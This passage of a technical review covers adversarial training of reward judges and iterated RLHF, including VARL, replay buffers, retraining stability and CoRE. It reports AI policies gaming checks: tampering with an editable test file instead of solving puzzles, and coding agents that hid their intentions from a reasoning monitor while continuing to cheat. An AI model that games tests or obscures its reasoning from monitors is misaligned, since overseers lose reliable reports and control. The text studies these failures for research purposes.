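| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.33 | 1 | 9.9 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

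The first function can be negative. A correct response with a D of 0.1 would then earn −2.2, while a wrong one earns 0, so the policy would learn to give wrong responses. The next two are always positive but have no upper limit. A single response with a D close to 1 could dominate an update based on a group of eight, which makes the policy gradient noisier. Using D itself avoids both problems. This analysis is the only support for that choice, because all the experiments use D and none compare it with the other functions.

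### Bug fixes, stories and a number puzzle

The main baselines were supervised training on the demonstrations, reinforcement learning with the check alone, and reinforcement learning with the discriminator alone.

| | Bug fixing | Stories | Number puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Training examples | 22,000 human fixes | 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories | 15,000 puzzles with solutions by o4-mini |
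| Check | Unit tests | Gemini model prefers the story to a human one | A test file that the policy can edit |
| Discriminator's input | Problem, buggy program and fix | Summary of the story | The files that the policy returns |
| Result with VARL | Accuracy from 50% to 65% | Win rate from 2% to 22% | True accuracy from 20% to 60% |

In bug fixing, VARL's gain is about 75 more correct programs out of 500. Training on the unit tests alone reached a similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL's edits inserted or deleted about as many tokens as human edits did. Supervised training and discriminator-only training also kept edits small, but neither improved accuracy much. The discriminator could apparently learn what human fixes look like without learning to tell whether a fix works.

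In one example, a program lost its data because Python's sort method returns nothing, and it also used a caret instead of the power operator. VARL's policy fixed both mistakes and kept the original calculation. The supervised model fixed only the caret, and the policy trained on tests alone replaced the calculation with one that gave wrong answers.

For stories, the check was a frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. During training, it compared each story with a human one for the same prompt, and the story passed if Gemini chose it over the human one. For the final evaluation, GPT-5.5 made the comparison with a different prompt, and VARL's stories won only 22% of the time. Training on Gemini's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the stories were much less varied and less like human writing than VARL's. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.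 About 30% were overwritten, while almost no human stories were.

The puzzle comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for studying reward hacking. The policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as 2, 29 and 54 to make 56 (54 / 2 + 29). It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test. The training reward runs the returned test, so the policy can pass by editing the test to accept anything. True accuracy is measured with the original test, which is not used in training.

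The policy trained with VARL nearly matched the true accuracy of one trained on the original test, and about 1% of its responses passed by tampering with the test. The policy trained on the flawed check alone stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Damani and colleagues repeated that baseline with KL penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the tampering rate stayed above 96% each time.

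According to the paper, the KL penalty for tampering is small because a tampered response can reuse most of the text that the supervised model would have written. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the supervised model tampers in 5% of its responses. A policy that always tampers but otherwise writes the same way has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3. Even the strongest of the three penalties would subtract only 0.03 from a reward of 1. A much stronger penalty might have reduced tampering, but it would also have discouraged correct solutions that the supervised model rarely writes, because the penalty does not distinguish them from equally unlikely responses that pass by tampering.

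### The rise in tampering near step 30

The tampering rate in the VARL run rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the policy, and that the lower reward pushed the policy back toward doing the arithmetic.

The formula for the optimal discriminator predicts such a fall. About 10% of the o4-mini demonstrations also tampered with the test. If half of the policy's passing responses did so, a tampered response would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. But by the same formula, tampering should not stay near 1%. At that level, the policy tampers less often than the demonstrations do, so a tampered response would score 0.91 and an honest one 0.48. The policy should drift back toward 10%.

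Several things may have prevented this. The policy may have tampered differently from o4-mini, so the discriminator could penalize one kind of tampering without the other. A policy that almost never tampers also gives the trainer few tampered responses to reinforce. Finally, VARL keeps old responses in the discriminator's training data, so the tampered ones from around step 30 could have kept the score for tampering low well after that.

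### Four measures against instability

VARL uses four measures to keep training stable. Damani and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove each one, so most of the evidence for these measures comes from other systems.

The first is a 20-step warm-up in which only the discriminator trains. Its scoring layer is new, so without the warm-up the policy would start by learning from nearly meaningless scores. Generative Adversarial Distillation also did worse without a warm-up.

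The second is to train the discriminator only on responses that pass the check. Otherwise it could tell the policy's responses from the demonstrations by detecting obvious errors, which the check already catches, and learn little about how the policy's correct responses differ from human ones. On the number puzzle, tampered responses pass the flawed check, so they still reach the discriminator.

The third is a replay buffer, a store of earlier responses. Half of the policy's examples in each discriminator batch come from recent passing responses, and the other half from a random sample of all passing responses so far. The buffer is meant to keep the discriminator from forgetting patterns in the policy's earlier responses.

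Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tested a similar buffer in *Escaping the Verifier*. They trained one language model as both policy and critic. The critic compared the policy's answer with an expert's and either picked out the expert's answer or declared a tie. Half of its comparisons came from the current batch and half from the whole training history. Removing the history lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of supervised training. Old samples helped far more here than in the early language GANs. Without the history, the critic's reward began to swing severely after roughly 300 steps, which they attribute to the policy cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Eventually the critic declared a tie every time, and learning stopped.

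A replay buffer also makes the discriminator's scores slower to reflect the policy's progress. Suppose the reference source produces response A 70% of the time and response B otherwise, 50% of the stored responses are A, and the current policy has just reached 70%. The discriminator compares the reference responses with an equal mixture of stored and current responses, 60% of which are A. At its optimum, it scores A at 0.54 and B at 0.43, so the policy keeps moving toward A even though it already matches the reference source. The overshoot should fade as newer responses enter the buffer.

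As a fourth measure, VARL keeps the discriminator from becoming too strong by updating it only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. Once updates stop, they resume when the policy becomes harder to recognize and accuracy falls again. Earlier GANs for three-dimensional data used a similar rule. *Inferring 3D Shapes from Image Collections using Adversarial Networks* (2019) skips the discriminator's update when its accuracy is above 75%. *Nonlinear 3D Cosmic Web Simulation with Heavy-Tailed Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses an 80% threshold and reports more stable training.

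In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, presented at ICLR 2026, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) instead use the policy's reward to decide when to train the discriminator. After a warm-up, it trains only if −log(1 − D) has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. Their discriminator therefore trains only once the policy has learned to fool it, whereas VARL's trains until it becomes too accurate.

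### Oscillating story lengths

These measures were not enough when the discriminator read the full text of the stories. It relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. The reward from Gemini's comparisons was also lower. Like response A in the two-response example, longer stories can score well until the policy makes them too long.

Damani and colleagues avoided most of this by having Gemini summarize each story under five headings, including plot, characters and style, and giving the discriminator only the summary. Training became steadier and the reward was higher. The summaries hide the story's length from the discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues did something similar when they removed length from their list of features.

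The summaries may also have changed what the discriminator learned. Gemini was instructed to assess coherence, emotional impact and originality, so its summaries gave the discriminator opinions about quality as well as descriptions of the story. The discriminator was still trained only to predict where a story came from, but it could use those opinions to do so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Gemini's judgment, not just from hiding the length.

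Cai and colleagues had similar trouble with creative writing. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poems, the poems improved overall, but the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated despite the replay buffer. They note that some of this oscillation could reflect real ambiguity, since a poem can be good in several styles. Damani and colleagues call instability from the nonstationary reward one of the main challenges of adversarial learning, and say their engineering reduced it but did not eliminate it.

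### The missing frozen control

Damani and colleagues did not run VARL with a frozen discriminator. Their baselines remove the discriminator, remove the check, or replace the discriminator with a KL penalty. These comparisons show that a co-trained discriminator adds something to the check, but not that it has to keep learning. The number puzzle would be a good place to test this, because a discriminator frozen after the warm-up would have been trained on few tampered responses from the policy and might have kept rewarding them when they became common.

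*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does compare frozen and updated discriminators in a related system. A 7-billion-parameter policy solves mathematics problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator judges whether each short section of the reasoning is sound. The policy's reward adds a score for a correct final answer to the share of sections judged sound. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the policy's sections from reference solutions and to give judgments that match whether the final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy on two years of the AIME contest.

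| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Answer check only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Answer check and frozen discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Discriminator updated on answer correctness | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Discriminator updated on origin labels | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Discriminator updated on both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

The frozen discriminator helped, and updating it added another 2.7 and 2.3 percentage points on the two years' contests. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gain from updating is less than one problem per contest. Unlike the frozen discriminator, the updated one also learned from reference solutions and answer checks during training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of updating from the effect of more data. Unlike Cooper's frozen run, VARL's did not collapse, perhaps because the policy still received the answer check directly.

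An updating discriminator may not need many updates either. Wu and colleagues trained a policy to add chords to a live melody. When they rewarded only harmony and a few musical rules, its chords became repetitive, despite a small KL penalty. Adding the discriminator raised a diversity score from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real music, and slightly improved harmony. After the warm-up, they updated the discriminator only 27 times in 800 policy updates, so it was frozen for nearly all of that time. They did not test whether it would have worked as well with no further updates.

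## Does retraining the reward model bring the moving target back?

Retraining a reward model changes the scores the policy trains on, just as updating a discriminator does. The main systems described so far differ in several ways that could determine whether this change causes problems.

| System | Labels | Judge updated | Data for each update | Policy restarts | Outside check | Frozen control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
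| SeqGAN | Origin | After a set number of policy updates | Latest samples | No | No | No |
| Christiano and colleagues | Quality | Throughout the run | Latest 3,000 labels (Atari) | No | No | Yes, with early labels only |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Quality | 19 times per run | All labels so far | No | No | Yes, with different labels |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Quality | Four generations | All labels so far | Yes | No | No |
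| Bai and colleagues | Quality | Roughly weekly | All labels so far | Yes | No | No |
| *Llama 2* | Quality | Over five policy versions | All labels so far | Yes | No | No |
| *DeepSeekMath* | Quality | Two rounds | Latest labels, 10% older data | No | Answer check | No |
| Wolf and colleagues | Quality | Every 6,000 policy steps | Varied | Varied | No | First round only |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Quality | Every 100,000 samples | Original labels, reweighted | No | No | Yes |
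| GAD | Origin | Every step | Latest samples | No | No | Yes, with a different warm-up |
| RLAC | Quality | Every round | Latest criteria | No | Fact lookup or tests | Yes |
| Cooper | Quality | Every step | Latest pairs | No | Answer check | Yes, with fewer labels |
| VARL | Origin | When accuracy is below 80% | Half recent, half from the whole run | No | Tests, or a frozen judge for stories | No |

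Most of the outside checks in the table are programs and lookups. The policy and the judge also can't control human labelers, though labelers make mistakes.

The clearest oscillations came from judges trained on origin labels, in VARL's story experiments and the poetry experiments of *Escaping the Verifier*. But those systems also differed from RLHF in their tasks and update schedules, so the table alone cannot show that the labels caused the oscillations. A simple calculation shows why they might have.

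### A changing estimate of a fixed quantity

The reward in iterated RLHF is nonstationary because the reward model's parameters change each round. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat this as part of what defines RLHF, since a person refines the objective repeatedly instead of specifying it ahead of time.

But a reward model's scores can change while the preferences they estimate stay the same. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, and the policy produces A with probability p and B otherwise. Two independent samples include both responses with probability 2p(1 − p). Only these mixed pairs carry information about the score gap between A and B, and A wins 73% of them whatever p is. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore lowest at the same gap in every round, log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

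The table compares this gap with the gap from origin labels, using the earlier reference source that produces A 70% of the time. Each gap is A's score minus B's.

| Policy's probability of A | Mixed pairs per 1,000 | Gap from quality labels | Gap from origin labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 420 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 180 | 1 | −1.35 |

With origin labels, the ranking reverses once the policy produces A more than 70% of the time, whereas with quality labels, the policy affects only the precision of the estimate. The standard error of the gap is about 0.1 with 500 mixed pairs and 0.17 with 180. If the policy produces A 99% of the time, only 20 pairs in 1,000 are mixed, and the standard error rises to 0.5, half the size of the gap. Keeping labels from earlier rounds avoids this loss of precision.

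With a fixed reference model, the best policy is therefore the same in every round, apart from noise in the labels. If the developer resets the reference model between rounds, the policy keeps moving toward A because of the reset, not because the reward changes.

This argument depends on labelers' preferences staying the same. They may not, as OpenAI found when its labelers' ratings drifted during an early version of its 2019 project. Such drift would change the target even if the policy did not change.

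### A reward model that is too simple

The calculation also assumes that the reward model can represent people's preferences. This is easy with two responses, because the model can assign any difference in reward between them. A real reward model has limited flexibility and may be unable to fit people's preferences across all responses at once. Training then finds the best overall fit for the responses in the data. The policy generates those responses, so the fit can change with the policy.

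Suppose that quality depends only on a response's length L, in words:

q(L) = −|L − 200|/100.

The best length is 200 words, and a response loses one point for every 100 words above or below that. The reward model is linear, r(L) = sL, so training can adjust only its slope s.

| Lengths in the training data | Best slope | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 words | +0.01 per word | Longer responses |
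| 200 to 300 words | −0.01 per word | Shorter responses |
| Both ranges equally | 0 | None |

The reward model is perfectly accurate within each of the first two ranges. Its errors begin at 200 words, where the true slope changes sign. If training against the first reward model lengthens the policy's responses by 100 words, they move from the first range to the second. Retraining the reward model on only the new responses reverses its slope, the policy returns to shorter responses, and the cycle repeats. The ranking of long and short responses flips in every round, as it does with a discriminator, even though every label is correct.

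Pooling the labels stops the oscillation. The combined data are symmetric around 200 words, so the best slope is zero and every response gets the same score, which leaves the policy with no signal. If its responses are spread evenly over either range, their average quality stays at −0.5, while a policy that always wrote 200 words would average 0.

Restarting the policy does not solve the problem either. If each new policy starts at 100 to 200 words, a reward model trained only on the second range pushes that policy into the 0 to 100 word range, where average quality is −1.5.

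A reward model whose slope could change at 200 words would fit all the data, so pooling would help. This may be why pooled labels and restarts worked best for Wolf and colleagues, whose reward models were much smaller than the gold model but evidently more flexible than a straight line.

### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. Even with unlimited labels on the original policy's responses, training only finds the parameters that fit those responses best. Unless the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, different parameters may fit the current policy's responses better.

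Their remedy is to weight each old comparison by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the original policy. People's preferences cancel out of this weight because their choice between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote the responses. For the same reason, the gap stayed at 1 in the two-response example.

The correction requires more data. The paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight, W, and the part due to random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If W is 10, keeping that part the same size takes 100 times as many comparisons as when W is 1. Weighting also cannot replace missing data. In the length example, no weighting of responses between 100 and 200 words would produce a negative slope.

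A small test supports the theory. The policy chose points on a plane where the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became inaccurate. When the reward model was retrained with weighting after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested the method on several language models. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's responses to reference responses. The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs.

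| Policy and task | Frozen reward model | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method beat a frozen reward model every time, by more on summaries than on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeler and evaluator, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. These results are weaker evidence for the theory than the two-dimensional test, which used the exact weights, because the language experiments made the weights almost equal to reduce noise. Moving the KL reference also produced much of the gain in the one test that separated the two changes.

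### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that influence their own future training data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In iterated RLHF, the reward model influences its future training data through the policy. The reward model is stable if retraining it on the resulting responses gives the same reward model.

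Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.)

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview with the same main title, gives a short derivation. If the parameters of two reward models are a distance Δ apart, the data they lead to differ by at most εΔ, so the gradients of their retraining losses differ by at most βεΔ. The curvature limits the distance between the two retrained models to βεΔ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance, and all starting points lead to the same stable model.

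RLHF does not clearly meet any of the three assumptions behind this result.

| Assumption | What it requires | Reward models in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity (γ) | On every example, the loss curves upward in all parameter directions | Not met by neural networks, or even by the linear model above, since two responses of equal length give no information about the slope |
| Smoothness (β) | Small changes in parameters or data change the gradient only slightly | Plausible over a limited range, but requires a measure of distance between texts |
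| Sensitivity (ε) | Small changes in the reward model change the responses only slightly | Depends on the KL penalty and on how long the policy trains |

Under a KL penalty, how much the best policy changes when the reward model is retrained depends on the penalty weight. If retraining changes the gap between two responses' scores by 0.01, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy changes by a factor of exp(0.01/weight). This factor is 1.02 with a weight of 0.5, but about 22,000 with a weight of 0.001. Without a penalty, changing two scores from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 moves the best policy entirely from one response to the other. A policy that trains only briefly in each round moves much less than the best policy does.

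The result also assumes that the data depend only on the current reward model. This is roughly true when a project restarts the policy in every round, as Anthropic did. If the policy continues from round to round, as in DeepSeekMath, the data also depend on earlier reward models.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats a simple example. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, much like the slopes in the length example.

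The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining has no general guarantee of convergence without these assumptions, but it may still converge. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. Iterated RLHF could therefore converge even though the original theorem does not apply to it.

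Farina and Perdomo obtain a more general result by allowing a mixture of models. If an algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, a random choice among all the models it produces is approximately stable, no matter how the data change in response to the models. For suitable convex losses, retraining on all past data is one such algorithm, so the result gives some support to pooling labels. In the 0-and-1 example, pooling keeps the prediction near one half instead of letting it jump between 0 and 1.

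A reward model can be stable without being useful. In the length example, pooling makes the model stable by reducing the slope to zero. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest possible prediction error on the data that results from using it. Low prediction error would not guarantee good responses either. If a policy always gave the same bad answer, there would be no preferences between its responses for the reward model to mispredict.

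### How often to update

The oscillation in the length example depends on how far the policy moves between updates. Suppose the policy's response lengths are spread evenly over a range of 100 words, and a slope of 0.01 shifts the whole range by 100 words. The middle of the range then alternates between 150 and 250 words.

Now suppose that the same slope shifts the range by only 20 words, and smaller slopes shift it proportionally less. If each reward model fits the quality of the latest responses by least squares, the middle of the range moves from 150 to 170, 186, 194 and 198. As the middle approaches 200, the data include responses on both sides of the peak, so the slope approaches zero. The policy converges as long as a slope of 0.01 shifts the range by less than about 67 words. Even a linear reward model is good enough in this case, because it only has to give the direction of the next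 small move.

Old data can slow this process. If most of the pooled labels come from responses shorter than 200 words, the slope stays positive after the policy reaches 200, and the policy overshoots. VARL's replay buffer causes the same kind of delay. Old labels make the reward model more precise but slow its response to new ones, so developers have to balance the two effects.

Frequent updates have their own drawbacks. Ackermann and colleagues needed 52 minutes to reweight the data and retrain the reward model, compared with 169 minutes for each stage of policy training. Retraining more often could improve the policy faster early in training, but it gave worse final results.

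Label type also affects how long a judge can safely stay frozen. A discriminator's ranking may become wrong as soon as the policy passes the reference distribution, and SeqGAN's outdated discriminator did become misleading. A reward model trained on quality labels remains useful until the policy produces responses that it scores inaccurately. Long intervals between retraining are therefore less risky for reward models than for discriminators, provided that something limits how far the policy moves.

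### Rewards measured against the current policy

The reward can also move when the judge is frozen. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use a frozen language model that reads two responses and chooses the better one. They turn its choices into rewards in two ways:

- **Self-competitive ranking** compares the policy's responses with one another. With eight responses, each one earns 0.1 for every other response it beats.
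- **Anchor-guided ranking** compares each response with eight anchors, which are responses from a fixed reference model. A response earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats.

In self-competitive ranking, the eight responses share 28 wins, so the average reward is always 0.35, however good the policy becomes. A response that once won all seven comparisons may later lose them all because the others have improved. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that if anchors came from the current policy, they would get stronger as the policy improved, creating a "moving-target objective". Anchors from a fixed model avoid this.

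This movement is milder than in a GAN. If the judge's choices follow a single scale of quality, a better response always beats at least as many opponents as a worse one, so the reward differences can change in size but the ranking cannot reverse. The ranking can reverse only if the preferences form a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the policy mostly produced A, C would then get the highest reward, and after the policy moved to C, B would get the highest reward.

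The experiments suggest that the moving comparison does little harm. The policy had 8 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table gives results for two sizes of judge, without the repeated votes the researchers used to reduce noise. The baseline uses the probability that the judge prefers a response to the policy's most likely response.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B judge | AlpacaEval 2, 8B judge | WildBench, 3B judge | WildBench, 8B judge |
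|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability baseline | 31.4 | 35.8 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Self-competitive | 36.4 | 38.7 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| Fixed anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |

Ranking responses against fixed anchors and ranking them against one another both clearly beat the baseline, and the two methods differed by at most 1.5 points. Fixed anchors did better in three of the four comparisons. But once every response beats all eight anchors, each response gets the same reward of 0.8 and the policy gradient vanishes. Ranking the policy's responses against one another still gives the better ones a higher reward.

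### Will iteration correct errors or hide them?

Leo Gao, who led the work on scaling laws for overoptimization, has compared iterated RLHF with GANs. The reward models in his experiments learned only from the original policy's responses, while a GAN's discriminator keeps learning from the generator's new outputs, so iterated RLHF is closer to a GAN than his experiments were. He still expects iteration to reduce overoptimization, mainly the part that β measures in his formula. He sees mode collapse in GANs, where the generator's output narrows to a few samples, as a largely separate problem.

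Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They agree that updating the judge can reduce distribution shift, but warn that the policy and judge may instead converge on a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking," in which the policy still exploits the judge but in ways that are harder to notice.

In one of the survey's examples, a monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning detected cheating better than one that saw only their actions. When training also rewarded the agents for satisfying the monitor, they learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, and they continued to cheat. This shows that a policy can adapt to oversight, but it does not test iterated RLHF, where new labels might have exposed the behavior. The survey also cites a model that learned from its own judgments but still needed human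 preference data to become a reliable judge.

The two views largely concern different errors. Gao's prediction applies to errors that labelers can recognize once the policy makes them, such as responses that are much too long. The survey's warning matters most for errors that labelers miss. Suppose B is correct, but labelers choose A 73% of the time because it sounds more confident. Every round of retraining then produces the same reward gap of 1 in favor of A. The target stays fixed in the wrong place, and more labels of the same kind only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

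Simulations with a gold reward model leave out errors of this kind, but OpenAI's 2019 labelers made one when they favored summaries with copied sentences. Collecting more labels during training would not have fixed this, because the labelers themselves rewarded the copying.

### CoRE: quality labels for an updating video judge

The survey recommends combining an updating judge with outside preference data or adversarial training. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines all three for a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator. Its judge scores compressed, partly generated videos, so gradients can pass from the judge to the generator.

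For each prompt, the data contain a preferred real video and a less preferred one. If g, h and l are the judge's scores for the generated, preferred and less preferred videos, the judge minimizes

−log σ(h − g) − 0.5 log σ(h − l).

The first term uses an origin label to rank a real video above a generated one. The second uses a quality label to rank two real videos. If the generator matched the preferred videos perfectly, the best judge under the first term alone would give them all the same score. The second term would still train the judge to distinguish better videos from worse ones.

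The judge trains for ten steps between generator updates. The generator also has three restraints:

- It gets no reward for scoring above a preferred real video for the same prompt.
- A second term pulls the judge's internal representation of the generated video toward that of the real one.
- The generator continues its original training on real videos.

The table gives scores from VBench, a standard test of generated video. The last column averages six measures, including the two shown. The version with fewer restraints also updated the judge, but it rewarded the generator for reaching a fixed high score and omitted the second restraint.

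| Training | Motion | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen judge, step 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updating judge, fewer restraints, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| The same, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CoRE, step 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

The frozen judge lowered image quality. With the updating judge and fewer restraints, the generator improved at first but eventually produced almost motionless videos. CoRE avoided this collapse, although its advantage over the original generator is uncertain. Two CoRE runs in the paper's appendix had motion scores of 81.9 and 84.7 at step 600, but their averages over the same six measures were 81.0 and 81.4, no better than before training.

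These comparisons change how the generator uses the judge's scores, so they do not isolate the effect of the quality labels. That would require training the same system with and without the second term of the judge's loss. Su and colleagues attribute much of CoRE's stability to rewarding the generator for matching a real video's score instead of reaching a fixed target. The generator could not reach the fixed target of 0.9 because the judge scored both real and generated videos near 0.55, so the generator was under constant pressure to change. With the relative target, this pressure disappeared on 44% of the generator's steps.
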